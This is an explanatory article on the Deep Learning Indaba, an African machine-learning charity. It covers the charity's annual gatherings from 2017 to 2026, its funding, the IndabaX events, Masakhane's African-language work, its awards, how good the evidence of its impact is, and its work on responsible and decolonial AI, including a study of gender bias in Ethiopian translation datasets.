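# The Deep Learning Indaba: African machine learning, responsible AI and African voices in AI governance

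## The annual gathering, from Johannesburg in 2017 to Lagos in 2026

The Deep Learning Indaba is a volunteer-run charity that works to strengthen artificial intelligence (AI) research in Africa. Its main event, also called the Deep Learning Indaba, is a week of teaching, talks and research presentations that moves around the continent. The event deals mostly with machine learning, in which computer systems learn patterns from data. Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. During the rest of the year, the charity supports local events called IndabaX, which have spread to 47 countries, and runs mentorship, awards and a publication track. "Indaba" is a Zulu word for a gathering at which people share news, discuss common affairs and give advice. Other African languages have words for the same custom, such as *baraza* in Kiswahili and *padare* in Shona.

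### The founders and their count

Eight people organised the first Indaba. Shakir Mohamed and Ulrich Paquet were research scientists at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, and Stephan Gouws worked at Google. Vukosi Marivate, Nyalleng Moorosi and Benjamin Rosman were at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a South African state research body. Willie Brink taught at Stellenbosch University, and Richard Klein at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, usually called Wits. They began planning the Indaba in February 2017 as a small series of lectures.

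The organisers based their case for the first gathering on a count of papers accepted at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's leading conference. *Strengthening African Machine Learning* (Mohamed, 2017), their account of that gathering, reports that no paper accepted in 2016 had an author at an African research institution. They still found none when they widened the search to ten years. The 2016 papers had more than 150 authors from the United Kingdom and more than 1,000 at American institutions. The organisers took some hope from India, whose institutions also had no accepted papers in 2006 but averaged about 20 authors a year by 2017.

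The organisers called the exercise highly simplified. They had counted accepted papers at a single conference without knowing how many Africans had submitted, so the zero could mean either that reviewers rejected their papers or that nobody submitted any. They had also counted by institution, which left out Africans working abroad; a paper by an African scientist at DeepMind would have counted as British.

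Elsewhere in the same document, they describe incentives in South Africa that probably explain part of the gap. Institutions rewarded journal articles over conference papers, although the most prestigious outlets in machine learning are conferences. The funding rules also divided the money for a paper among its authors' institutions, which made collaboration expensive. Some good African work may therefore have gone to journals, where a count of NIPS papers would miss it. That would shrink the gap, but it probably doesn't explain ten years without a single paper.

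### Johannesburg, 2017

The first gathering ran from 10 to 15 September 2017 at Wits University. Almost 750 people applied. In *Building AI, the African way* (2026), the university recalled being "blown away by the interest".

Applicants rated their own ability in calculus, linear algebra and programming, and wrote a statement of why they wanted to come. Three organisers ranked them on both, sorted them into clear acceptances, clear rejections and borderline cases, and filled the remaining places from the borderline group. They gave priority to postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, then master's students, then undergraduates, and capped industry participants at 70. They asked for no reference letters and tried not to open CVs, because they thought both introduced bias and provided little useful information. The motivation statement counted for more than applicants may have realised,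 and the organisers later conceded that it favours people who write good English.

Almost 300 people came, from 22 African countries and 33 African research institutions. The week combined a summer school with a research conference. It had five days of lectures, building from foundations to current research, with matching coding sessions. There were also recruitment stands, social events and evening poster sessions, where students presented their work and answered questions. The 157 posters covered subjects from malaria diagnosis and water shortages to the translation of local languages and the structure of large primes. The invited speakers quietly scored the posters, and 37 students won prizes, including two who won a trip to that year's NIPS.

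Women made up 26% of attendees, a larger share than among applicants. The organisers were less satisfied with the event's racial representation. They wrote that, in the rush of the first year, the selection process had not let them use every available means of redress. They also reported that many attendees found the coding sessions hard, that the internet connection was unreliable, and that few academics came, which left students short of possible supervisors.

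The budget for a planned 350 people was R1,594,324 (about $118,000). Events and catering took R1,147,839, or 72%, and student support took R313,255. Facilities and infrastructure took only R133,230 because Wits provided the lecture theatre and laboratories. DeepMind was the largest of 14 sponsors, which also included Google, IBM, the South African banks Standard Bank and ABSA, the retailer Makro, the national Department of Science and Technology, and Wits. The organisers had sought local sponsors to show students that careers existed at home. Students and postdoctoral researchers paid no registration fee.

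Speakers had to find their own travel money, and there was no budget for cloud computing with graphics processors, the chips that run deep learning. Wits absorbed the administrative and legal costs. The most serious gap, for an event meant to be pan-African, was funding for travel from outside South Africa. Mohamed puts the number of students with paid travel and accommodation at 70, but the breakdown by nationality adds up to 80: 66 South Africans, ten Batswana, two Malagasy, one Namibian and one Zimbabwean. On either total, the large majority of funded students were South African.

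### Moving around the continent

The organisers chose South Africa again for 2018 to keep up momentum and try out changes before taking the event elsewhere. Stellenbosch University, in *Artificial Intelligence in Africa promoted with Deep Learning Indaba conference* (2018), expected a little over 500 participants that September, from 30 African countries and 19 others. The University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona* (2019) later put attendance at 650, more than double the first year's. The programme included parallel sessions for the first time. In 2019 the Indaba moved from South Africa to Nairobi.

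The Indaba then stopped for two years. The list of past editions on its website, beside the post *2026, the year we shine* (2025), goes from 2019 to 2022. According to the Wikipedia article *Deep Learning Indaba*, Covid-19 caused the 2020 cancellation, and the gathering returned in 2022 at Sup'Com, a communications engineering school in Tunis. The University of Ghana in Accra hosted the next edition in September 2023. Hosting arrangements seem to have been fairly informal at that stage. Khadija Iddrisu, a researcher who had attended an earlier edition, recounts in the Insight Centre's *Khadija Iddrisu at the Deep Learning Indaba Conference* that the organisers invited her to pitch for Ghana and that she supplied information on possible venues.

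The gap has made the numbering inconsistent. In *Building Africa's AI Future Together* (2025), Tejumade Afonja, a general chair of the 2025 event, calls it the seventh, which is right if one counts only the gatherings that took place. Accounts of the 2026 event variously call it the eighth and the ninth, so it is safer to identify gatherings by year.

### Dakar and Kigali

The fullest figures are for 2024 and 2025, when the Indaba began publishing a yearly impact report on its own activities and results. The Dakar numbers below come from its 2024 impact report and the Kigali numbers from its *Urunana Impact Report* (2025). The 2017 figures are there for comparison.

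| | Johannesburg 2017 | Dakar 2024 | Kigali 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | almost 750 | 2,775 | 2,974 |
| Attendance in person | almost 300 | 617 | 988 |
| African countries | 22 | 37 | 43 or 47 |
| Women | 26% | 40% | 40% or 44% |
| People with travel support | 70 or 80 | 200 | 390 |

Between Dakar in 2024 and Kigali in 2025, applications rose by 7% and attendance by 60%. There was roughly one place for every three applicants in 2025, compared with one for every four or five in 2024, although attendance may include speakers and sponsors' staff who never applied. Travel support grew even faster. The 200 people in the Dakar column held full travel scholarships, and the charity also gave 317 accommodation grants that year. The Kigali figure is for "travel grants", so the two may not cover quite the same costs. Even so, travel support, the weakness the founders had listed first in 2017,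 had become one of the Indaba's larger commitments. The biggest groups in Kigali came from Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda rather than Rwanda, the host. The shortage of academics had also eased, with 120 early-career researchers and faculty members present.

The last column has double entries because the Indaba's own figures differ. Its summary of 2025 gives the number of African countries represented as 47, while its section on delivery, like Afonja, gives 43. Women are 40% of participants on one page and 43.6% on another. The 2025 document also describes a fall in women's participation from 50% the year before, but the Indaba's report for that year put it at 40%, in which case there was no fall. The 2025 document describes most attendees as students, yet the undergraduates, master's students and doctoral researchers it lists add up to 358, a little over a third of the 988 attendees. The growth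 is far too large to be a counting error, but with discrepancies like these, small changes from one year to the next, particularly in the share of women, carry little information.

By the Kigali gathering, the programme had 12 workshops, chosen from 42 proposals, along with tutorials, mentoring sessions and 277 posters, and more than 200 people followed online. The event's size caused problems. The organisers noted thin attendance at some keynotes, which they blamed on too many parallel activities and perhaps the length of the week. Food queues were long, portions ran short at busy times and drinking water was hard to find. Attendees complained about the Wi-Fi, as the founders had eight years earlier. The organisers also concluded that the poster sessions needed a fundamental redesign.

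The effects of attendance are much less clear. The charity acknowledges that it did not systematically gather evidence on careers and leadership before 2025. It now plans to survey alumni at the end of the event and again six and twelve months later.

### Lagos, 2026

The most recent gathering took place at Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos from 2 to 7 August 2026. The Deep Learning Indaba (2026) event page gives its theme as "Sovereign Intelligence. African Scale" and defines sovereign intelligence as Africa's ability to build, steward and understand its own systems, data and scientific direction. The call for tutorials, now the Deep Learning Indaba's *Accepted Tutorials & Skill Sessions* (2026), gave the second half of the theme as "Africa's Path in a Frontier AI World". Hellina Hailu Nigatu, who ran a workshop there, writes in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (2026) that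 much of the week's conversation was about sovereignty and that people were far from agreed on what the word meant.

The programme extended beyond the theme to include African-language technology, climate and health, intellectual property law, graphics processor programming, and practical sessions on AI safety, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Admission had also changed since Dakar two years earlier, when an independent panel selected the attendees. General delegates could now enter a lottery for paid tickets or apply for financial aid by an earlier deadline.

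Only a forecast of attendance is available for Lagos, so Kigali's 988 remains the highest confirmed figure. Brand Times' *Deep Learning Indaba 2026* (2026), an announcement published before the event, forecast more than 1,000 people from 45 countries. Marivate, who gave a keynote, described the week afterwards in *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* (2026) but did not include an attendance figure. The Indaba issued its Dakar report the following March and its Kigali report the following May, so a count for Lagos may not come until spring 2027.

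### Who runs it and who pays

In 2017 the Indaba was not a legal entity, and sponsors' money passed through a project account at Wits. It is now Deep Learning Indaba Limited, a registered charity in England and Wales and a British company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders. It is therefore legally accountable to British regulators, although its purpose is African ownership of AI.

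The Deep Learning Indaba's *2026 Organisers* (2026) lists five trustees: Mohamed (the chair), Paquet, Kathleen Siminyu, Emily Muller and Bruno Ssekiwere. Two of the eight original organisers thus remain on the board, which Marivate left in December 2025. Muller was a general chair of the Dakar event, and Ssekiwere of the Kigali event. Each year's general chairs work with a local committee in the host country and with volunteer committees for areas such as the programme, applications, travel and sponsorship. The travel committee for Lagos had its own visa team. The charity counted 67 organisers, 19 chairs and 36 other volunteers for Kigali, and more than 300 people offered to help with the next edition.

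In 2024 the charity raised more than $700,000, about six times the 2017 budget in dollars. The founders had estimated that an event for 700 people in South Africa would cost about $396,000. The money raised in 2024 also pays for the charity's other programmes, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures, but the trustees say that the annual gathering is the major expense and that its costs are rising. For 2025 the Indaba published shares of its budget but no total. The largest donor supplied less than 15%, and more than half came from more than seven donors that had given consistently for over four years.

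The 2025 donors are a broader group than the 2017 sponsors. Companies have been joined by foundations and public funders, including the Gates Foundation, Wellcome, the Mastercard Foundation, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry. The list also includes Apple, Microsoft and IBM, African firms such as Kenya Airways and data354, and Rwandan government bodies. Google and Google DeepMind are listed separately. If the charity also counts them separately when applying its 15% ceiling, their combined share could exceed 15%, which matters to anyone worried about the influence of foreign companies. Both were sponsors again for Lagos, at the Mawenzi level, according to Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026* (2026). That level is listed first on the event page.

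The trustees want more donors to commit for several years at a time, because the charity still has to raise much of its money separately for each edition. The next edition is due in South Africa in 2027, ten years after the first. *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* names the country but not a host university, so a return to Wits is unconfirmed. From 2028, countries will bid to host.

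## The IndabaX network, the awards and the research programmes

The annual gathering has room for about a third of its applicants and may not return to a country for years. Since 2018, people have also been able to organise similar but smaller events, called IndabaX, in their own countries.

### How an IndabaX works

The Deep Learning Indaba presented the first round of IndabaX as an experiment. It asked for proposals by December 2017 for one-day events the following spring, and 13 events took place. *IndabaX*, a post on the fast.ai forum, named 12 of the host countries, nearly all in southern and eastern Africa.

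Under the Deep Learning Indaba's *IndabaX2024 Call for Hosts*, any team on the continent can apply to host an event, using a short form in English, French, Arabic or Swahili. The team explains why it wants to host one, what it plans for the programme, how it will attract people from outside its institution and what it needs. The event should take place at a local university, partly because a university can receive money from abroad and account for it. Where that is difficult, the Indaba may pay suppliers directly.

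Successful teams can get a grant, publicity, help with planning and speakers, and the use of Baobab, the Indaba's software for managing events and attendees. They also have monthly calls and a written guide. In its 2024 impact report, the Deep Learning Indaba gave the maximum grant as $2,000 and called raising it the programme's key challenge. That is less than $7 per person for an event with 300 people, so the larger events must depend heavily on local sponsors and universities.

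The local team decides almost everything else, including the date, length, subject and format. It can stream lectures for a day, teach coding, hold a research workshop or run a hackathon, in which teams compete to solve a problem in a short time. In return, it adopts the Indaba's code of conduct, sets aside time to discuss how to spread machine learning skills, and sends a report with receipts. The Indaba encourages each event to aim for at least 35% women.

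Nigeria's team now does much more than hold a one-day meeting. *Call for Speakers* announced the seventh IndabaX Nigeria for May 2026 at the University of Ibadan, with more than 500 people expected. The theme was AI that works with limited computing power, data and electricity. The organisers also published their own peer-reviewed volume, for which they accepted 32 of 176 submissions, or 18.2% (Folorunso, Ogundokun and Oladipo, 2026, *Preface*). By comparison, the annual Indaba had received about 95 papers the year before.

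Several papers in the *Proceedings of IndabaX Nigeria 2026* (2026) follow the theme closely. One is about compressing a model that recognises cassava leaf disease so that it can run on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Another is about detecting phishing emails in Nigerian Pidgin. The volume also includes a benchmark for Bangla, a South Asian language, so counting its papers would overestimate the amount of research on Nigeria, or even on Africa.

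### Has the network kept growing?

IndabaX reached 27 countries in 2019, fell to 23 in 2021 during the pandemic, then rose to 25 in 2022 and 36 in 2023. The Indaba's 2024 impact report gives a figure of 47 countries for that year, but its *Empowering Africa's AI Future* gives "at most 40".

The larger figure counts the countries that the Indaba selected, whether or not their events took place. The 2024 report mentions three cancellations, but its country-by-country list includes six events that did not happen: Angola, the Central African Republic, Egypt, Mauritius, Sierra Leone and Sudan. That leaves 41 events. Equatorial Guinea held its 2024 event in January 2025, so 40 took place in 2024, which matches the lower figure.

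The Indaba selected 47 countries for IndabaX in both 2024 and 2025, while the number of events held rose from 41 to 44. Its 2025 impact report lists "continued expansion of IndabaX across 47 countries" among its achievements, but only the number of events grew. Gabon, Seychelles, South Sudan, and São Tomé and Príncipe joined in 2025, so four countries from the 2024 selection must have dropped out.

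Attendance figures don't show growth either. The Deep Learning Indaba put total IndabaX attendance in 2025 at 6,000, but its estimates for the 41 events of the previous round add up to about 7,600. Attendance may not have fallen, because the earlier estimates are round numbers and some were probably too high. For example, the estimate for Rwanda was 200, while a local organiser recalls "over 150" in the Deep Learning Indaba's *When Community Leads*. The 2025 highlights are also doubtful evidence for that year, because they repeat details from the 2024 list, including the equal split between men and women in the final of Burkina Faso's hackathon.

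Africa has 54 countries, so the network cannot grow much more by adding new ones. It matters more now whether local teams last, and there are some good signs. After missing 2024, IndabaX Egypt announced a two-day event for July 2025, and IndabaX Sudan planned one on the theme "The Resilience Rebuild". The same organiser in Rwanda was the only person from the local community at the 2022 Indaba. Six Rwandans and more than ten others from that community went the following year, and in 2025 Rwanda hosted the main event. The organiser gives much of the credit to the grassroots groups, along with Rwanda's visa policy and conference industry.

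### Masakhane and the other research communities

Workshops at the annual gathering have brought together people from different countries who work on the same subject. By the Indaba's account, four lasting communities began as workshops there: Masakhane for African languages, SisonkeBiotik for health, Ro'ya for computer vision and AfriClimate AI for climate. A computer vision summer school and a robotics workshop also later held independent events. AfriClimate AI, one of the newer groups, held a workshop in Dakar in 2024 that included research by Danielle Tsemo on flood forecasting.

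Masakhane is the best documented of the four. It works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and began with machine translation. *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper from the group, confirms that it was "Founded at the *Deep Learning Indaba 2019*". Stellenbosch University names the founder as Jade Abbott, a machine learning engineer. Abbott and the volunteers who joined her, rather than the Indaba, built the organisation.

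The founding paper dates a survey of 37 participants to February 2019, months before that year's Indaba. This is probably an error for February 2020, shortly before the paper appeared, although the work could have started informally before the launch.

Masakhane was short of usable text. Developers of language systems usually collect large amounts of writing from the web, but most African languages have little there, and what exists can be of poor quality. Adelani (2022) found this in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages* when he tested word representations for Twi and Yorùbá that others had trained on web text. He got better results by training on text he had selected for quality.

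Masakhane therefore recruits the speakers of a language as researchers. Some members write and translate texts, while others organise them into datasets, train the systems or evaluate the output. They work together online and share their code and results. The affiliations in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) include Google Research, several universities, South Africa's Parliament and a college of dental technology in Enugu, Nigeria. The founding paper lists a symbol for the whole community first, followed by its authors in random order.

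The method produced results quickly. *Lanfrica* (2020) reports that by February 2020 more than 25 contributors had published over 35 translation results for more than 29 African languages. The survey *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) put the total at more than 38 languages after about two years. A language could be included in these totals long before it had a translation system good enough for everyday use.

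Adelani's doctoral thesis, completed in Germany in collaboration with Masakhane, shows the method at a larger scale. Local coordinators supervised the collection and labelling of data in 21 African languages. The datasets covered translation and named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Human labelling is expensive, so the team aimed for only about 2,000 sentences per language for names and 2,000 to 5,000 sentence pairs for translation. Adelani then trained existing large translation models further on these small datasets. This worked better than the other ways he tried to extend the models to new languages and to news text.

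A more recent test of scientific translation, whose abstract appears on Jade Abbott's ACL Anthology page, suggests that this is still a useful approach. When translating single sentences, the best proprietary model, GPT-5.4, scored 68.3 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. NLLB-1.3B, a much smaller open model, scored 67.3 after further training. The gap was wider for whole documents, where the best proprietary models scored 48.3 and the best open one scored 44.0.

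The Indaba has also helped to fund this work. In 2024 it reported distributing about $500,000 from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets. The report's summary lists five African-language projects, but the main text describes only four: machine translation, Nigerian languages, Portuguese-language resources, and the adaptation of systems to new subjects. Masakhane's research foundation was a key recipient in each. By 2025 the Indaba also listed Masakhane among its donors.

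### The awards

The awards programme is almost as old as IndabaX. In *Outcomes of 2019 Kambule and Maathai Awards*, Mohamed (writing as Shakir, 2019) described recognition as one of the organisation's three main lines of work, alongside community and leadership. The programme now has four regular awards.

| Award | What it rewards | Named after | 2026 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kambule | A doctoral thesis at an African university | Thamsanqa Kambule, South African mathematician and teacher | Everlyn Chimoto, Kenya |
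| Alele-Williams | A master's thesis at an African university | Grace Alele-Williams, Nigerian mathematician and campaigner for access to education | Akinbobola Adegboyega, Nigeria |
| Maathai | Work by African innovators that has a practical effect | Wangari Maathai, Kenyan environmental campaigner | Hellina Hailu Nigatu, Ethiopia |
| Cheikh Anta Diop | Research, teaching and community service by early- and mid-career academics at African universities | Cheikh Anta Diop, Senegalese scientist and intellectual | Omneya Attallah, Egypt |

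Candidates go through nomination, letters of reference and external review. For the doctoral prize, the Deep Learning Indaba's *Thamsanqa Kambule Doctoral Dissertation Award*, reviewers judge each thesis on its technical depth, likely impact, presentation and role in strengthening African machine learning. Theses can be in any language.

The thesis prizes have mostly gone to students at South African universities, who made up seven of the eight winners and runners-up in 2024 and 2025. This probably reflects where students can find a supervisor in the field more than where the talent is. The 2026 master's prizes went to students in Nigeria and Tunisia.

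Chimoto's winning thesis is about building translation systems when both data and computing power are scarce. One part deals with data pruning, choosing the most useful training examples and discarding the rest. Her method, CAT, used half the data and kept 92% of the performance of a system trained on all of it, and choosing the examples required no extra computation. A team with limited access to processors might well accept that loss of quality for a much shorter training run. However, the prize citation does not include the score for a randomly chosen half, so it is unclear how much of the 92% comes from the way CAT chooses examples.

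Pruning helps less when a language has hardly any data to discard, and other parts of the thesis address that problem. Chimoto aligned sentences for Marama, a dialect of the Kenyan language Luhya, so that translation systems could learn from matching pairs. She also used automatic quality scores to select the most useful data. Her GrammaMT method uses grammatical examples. As few as 21 of them raised scores for endangered languages by more than 12 points on BLEU, a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations.

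Some winners also come from the Indaba's network. Abdel-aziz Harane Abounounou, the 2026 Maathai runner-up, ran two editions of IndabaX Chad. His project has collected more than 68,000 transcribed recordings from speakers of the Sara languages. Existing digital tools cover only two of Chad's 123 languages.

### Mentorship, the Ideathon and the proceedings

The mentorship programme started in 2020 to help researchers who were isolated or had no experienced supervisor. By the end of 2024 it had more than 400 mentors and had completed 649 sessions from 955 sign-ups. In 2025 the Indaba counted 135 pairs of mentors and mentees, of which 20 were for papers, 54 for project ideas and the rest for other professional support. Authors can send a draft a month before the submission deadline and get comments within four weeks. According to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Call for Papers*, the mentors who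 comment on a draft do not review the final version.

The Ideathon is a competition for small grants. Teams propose a research project or an application, work on it with a mentor and pitch it to judges. Entries rose from 22 in 2023 to 29 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Fourteen of the 2025 teams reached the final pitch and four won. The winning projects were an app that detects counterfeit medicines, a maternal health service, software that helps satellites avoid collisions, and a wildlife camera system designed to recognise rare species.

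Amathambo AI, an earlier winner, became a company that makes staff rosters for hospitals, and doctors in South African public hospitals were trying out its software in 2024. It had also won $38,000 from the Mandela Rhodes Foundation. A Zambian team that estimates the weight of fish from video was still paying for its own expert measurements, which suggests that the Indaba's small grants pay for only a limited amount of a project's work. The Indaba chose which projects to describe, so judging the programme would require knowing what became of the other winners.

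The research track became more formal in 2025. The Indaba received 80 papers in 2023 and reviewed 48 in 2024, when it introduced a route to journal publication. In 2025 it received 95, although other pages of the same report give 93 and 96. It recruited 87 reviewers, trained them and hid the authors' names from them. The 19 accepted papers were published as the first full Indaba proceedings in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, an established series that also carries the Nigerian volume. This gives authors a permanent publication that others can find and cite.

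The Indaba's featured paper from 2025 is *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (2025). Paul (2025), reporting on the Kigali gathering for the University of Hamburg, lists its authors as Kedir Yassin Hussen, Walelign Tewabe Sewunetie, Abinew Ali Ayele and others. They examined 20 language models and found that they supported only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, or about 2%. Four languages dominated across all the models. The paper won the gathering's best paper award, according to a co-author's announcement, *Best Paper Award at DeepLearning Indaba 2025* (2025).

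Hussen and colleagues attribute the gap to scarce data, the cost of training and how models split text into pieces before processing it. Developers design that step mainly for widely used languages, so a sentence in an African language may be split into many more pieces, making it slower and more expensive to process. Some languages also have complex word forms or no standard spelling.

The 2% figure is a share of languages, not of people. Most of the 42 languages have many speakers or official status, so the models cover far more than 2% of Africans. But a language can count as supported even if the model handles it badly.

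### How good is the evidence of effect?

Participants in the 2025 survey rated the Indaba 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their ideas about future study or careers. Some said it had led them to a thesis supervisor, a collaboration or a publication. But the Indaba did not publish how many people gave a rating, and the survey had no comparison group. People who apply, win a place and then fill in a survey are likely to be more motivated than most, and many might have built careers in AI anyway.

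In its 2024 report, the Indaba wrote that it knew of effects on study and employment only "anecdotally". Yet it also concluded that its impacts "would not have been achieved in other ways", which anecdotes cannot establish. A year later it acknowledged that it had not systematically evidenced its longer-term outcomes. Some of the 2025 evidence doesn't measure change. Under the aim of developing leaders, for example, the Indaba lists the percentages of participants who were teaching staff, research fellows and junior academics, but they may have held the same jobs before they came.

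A few individual accounts are more informative. *Towards Neural Machine Translation for African Languages* (2018) thanks the Indaba's organisers in its acknowledgements and says that without the event "we would never have met". Devon Jarvis, runner-up for the 2026 Kambule award, started learning machine learning while volunteering at the first Indaba. These cases make it very likely that the Indaba has changed some careers, but they don't show how many.

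Publication counts can't settle the matter either. Ezugwu, Oyelade and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Research Trends in Africa*, found 2,761 documents on machine learning from African countries in a major journal index between 1993 and 2021. The 20 universities in their list of abbreviations, presumably among the most productive, are all in Egypt, South Africa or Tunisia. Ten are in Egypt, where the Indaba has never held its annual gathering. The total is far higher than the founders' count of zero African papers at NIPS 2016, largely because it covers journals and a much longer period. Ezugwu and colleagues credit the Indaba with promoting much of the continent's research, but their count doesn't measure the Indaba's effect.

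More African authors at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, the field's main conferences, would be evidence that the original gap is closing, but would not show that the Indaba was responsible. Over the same years, the whole field grew, free teaching materials improved, and companies and foundations funded African research. The Indaba also selects people who are already likely to publish, so measuring its effect on publication would require comparing its alumni's paper counts with those of similar people who did not attend.

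The planned alumni surveys will record what happens to people after the event, but not what would have happened had they not attended. The Indaba could estimate this by following both the winners and the losers of the ticket lottery for Lagos, since the two groups would differ mainly by chance. The results would apply only to people who could pay for a ticket, not to the students who depend on the Indaba's travel grants.

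## Responsible and decolonial AI

The founders also wanted more Africans in machine learning because they expected this to make AI less biased. In his account of the first gathering, Mohamed listed software for predicting reoffending that was biased against black people, algorithms that had learned prejudices about women, and systems that their developers claimed could identify gay people from photographs. He wrote that Africans had a critical role in finding and correcting such biases at the design stage, and that more diverse research teams were the first step.

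The argument is convincing about noticing bias, since a Tigrinya speaker will catch errors that a team in California would miss. Preventing bias is harder, because it also depends on who chooses the data, who pays for the work and who can stop a system's release.

### Sessions on responsible AI

Mohamed promised in 2017 that later gatherings would discuss the ethical and social effects of AI. The Indaba has a code of ethics. It held a workshop on fairness with UNESCO in 2019 and a tutorial on responsible AI in 2024. According to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026), the Kigali workshops covered trustworthy and responsible AI, with an emphasis on ethics, data governance and public engagement. Some papers in the 2025 proceedings examined bias in machine learning for health and education.

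For its Lagos meeting, the Deep Learning Indaba (2026) chose 22 of 67 proposed workshops and sessions, although two titles appear twice on its list. One of the workshops chosen was the fourth TrustAI workshop, on whether large language models can be trusted as judges. Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, because this is much cheaper than paying people to read them. But a model that handles Hausa or Wolof poorly may give a high grade to a fluent answer that is wrong, and the developers won't know unless speakers of the language check the grades.

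Such a judge could miss when a translation gets the facts right but loses the feeling of the original. For a prize-winning master's thesis, Akinbobola Adegboyega tested how well four language models preserved emotion in translations involving Yorùbá, using more than 200 pairs of paragraphs that native speakers had verified, and identified six distinct ways they failed.

The Indaba's programme seems to deal mainly with harm that existing AI systems do to people. Neither the Indaba's summary of the 2025 workshops nor any of the 2026 workshop titles mentions catastrophic risk, loss of control or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The closest is a practical session on red-teaming for AI safety in African contexts. Titles are a crude guide, though, and speakers may well have raised these subjects elsewhere.

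### The argument of *Decolonial AI*

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Mohamed, Png and Isaac looked for the roots of such harm in colonial history. Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png was at the University of Oxford. The paper presents their own views rather than an Indaba position. A disclaimer describes its opinions as personal, and neither Png nor Isaac was among the eight organisers of the first gathering. The paper mentions the Indaba once, alongside Data for Black Lives, Black in AI and Queer in AI, as an example of the kind of grassroots community the three want to support.

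Their central term is coloniality, which they define, following the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, as "what survives colonialism". It refers to the patterns of power between coloniser and colonised that lasted after colonies became independent. Following the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, they argue that these patterns work through control of authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. They call centres of power metropoles and places with less power peripheries. They suggest that today's technology companies could count as metropoles, with consumers and civil society on the periphery.

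They sort the harms of AI into three categories:

- **Algorithmic oppression** is the use of automated systems to keep one social group below another. One example is hate-speech software that labelled Black and queer ways of speaking as toxic.
- **Algorithmic exploitation** occurs when institutions take unfair advantage of people, often already marginalised, to build or test AI. The authors cite Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, which tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection law was weaker there.
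- **Algorithmic dispossession** describes rules that concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a few. At the G20 summit in 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows that they felt did not represent their interests.

The claim that Cambridge Analytica meant to use the tools later in American and British elections fits Nigeria better than Kenya. The American election for which the firm is best known took place in 2016, before the Kenyan one.

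The paper proposes three remedies. The first is a "critical technical practice", in which developers question their own assumptions as they work, instead of leaving ethics to a later review. The second is for the centre to learn from the periphery, through dialogue, shared design and documents that state what a dataset or model leaves out. One example is a system for scoring toxic comments, whose developers improved and documented it after affected users exposed its limitations. The third is to build political communities that can own AI systems, contest their decisions and have them reversed.

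Mohamed and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI safety. The Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines from 2017, gave priority to autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence. Mohamed and colleagues accept that both issues are critical, but object that the guidelines ignored the people who would suffer first, such as those in conflict zones in developing countries. They also ask whose values researchers mean when they propose to align AI with human values, and who gets to decide, which are questions that people who take catastrophic risk very seriously also need to answer.

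Rachel Adams, who writes on AI and colonialism, has asked whether AI can be decolonised at all. The paper's own remedies give reason for doubt, because a large company can adopt fairness measures, better documentation and community consultation while keeping its data, computers and profits. If coloniality is about who holds power, a more reflective company is still a metropole, and two of the paper's three authors worked for one. The concept is also very broad. The paper's examples include India's national identity system and street cameras in Singapore, both projects of independent governments, and it offers no test for telling a colonial inheritance from ordinary greed, carelessness or authoritarian rule.

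The paper anticipates some of this. It warns that talk of centres and peripheries can reduce the world to crude opposites, and it calls its remedies tactics rather than a solution. Its third tactic would also take some power away from developers. But the best defence of the framework is that it prompts useful questions early. Anyone who had asked in 2015 why a British firm was trying out election software in Nigeria, and whether it could legally do the same at home, would have been worried about Cambridge Analytica well before the scandal of 2018. The framework is good for spotting trouble, even if it can't settle what caused it, but it gives much less guidance on how to get a powerful company to hand anything over.

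### Gender bias in three Ethiopian languages

Hellina Hailu Nigatu's project, which won the Indaba's 2026 Maathai award, is a more practical test of the founders' claim about bias. Nigatu paid for it with a scholar's fund from FAccT, a research conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and planned a year of work with four women students in Addis Ababa. According to the Indaba, seven Ethiopian women students eventually took part as paid researchers and received mentoring and access to computing power.

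Researchers, including Nigatu, had already tested translation systems for Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya by translating a set of English sentences about occupations. That method finds only the stereotypes the English test was built to find, and English grammar lacks many of the relevant gender distinctions. The Amharic verb for "learn", for example, changes form depending on whether the subject is a man or a woman. Grammatical gender can also depend on size, so in Amharic a big car is masculine and a small one feminine. Some men's names, such as the Amharic for "his government", have no female equivalent.

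Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages*, therefore examined the original text in each language. The seven co-authors, presumably the seven students, were all at universities in Addis Ababa. Between them, they found datasets, trained models, wrote test sentences and labelled results. Nigatu led the project, ran some of the experiments and wrote most of the paper.

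The team studied four datasets. NLLB, which researchers at Meta had collected automatically from the web, was by far the largest, with 16.1 million sentence pairs for Amharic, 3.2 million for Afan Oromo and 1.4 million for Tigrinya. The other three are benchmarks of about 2,000 pairs per language, which developers use to test translation systems.

To measure how often women appeared, the team trained models to pick out people's names, and native speakers labelled a sample as typically male, female or neutral. Women's names made up less than 20% in every dataset. The team also used software that detects the gender marked on verbs, and found gaps of up to 72 percentage points between masculine and feminine forms. The names are the stronger evidence, because a masculine verb doesn't always describe a man. Tigrinya uses a masculine form for mixed groups, and every Amharic noun has a gender.

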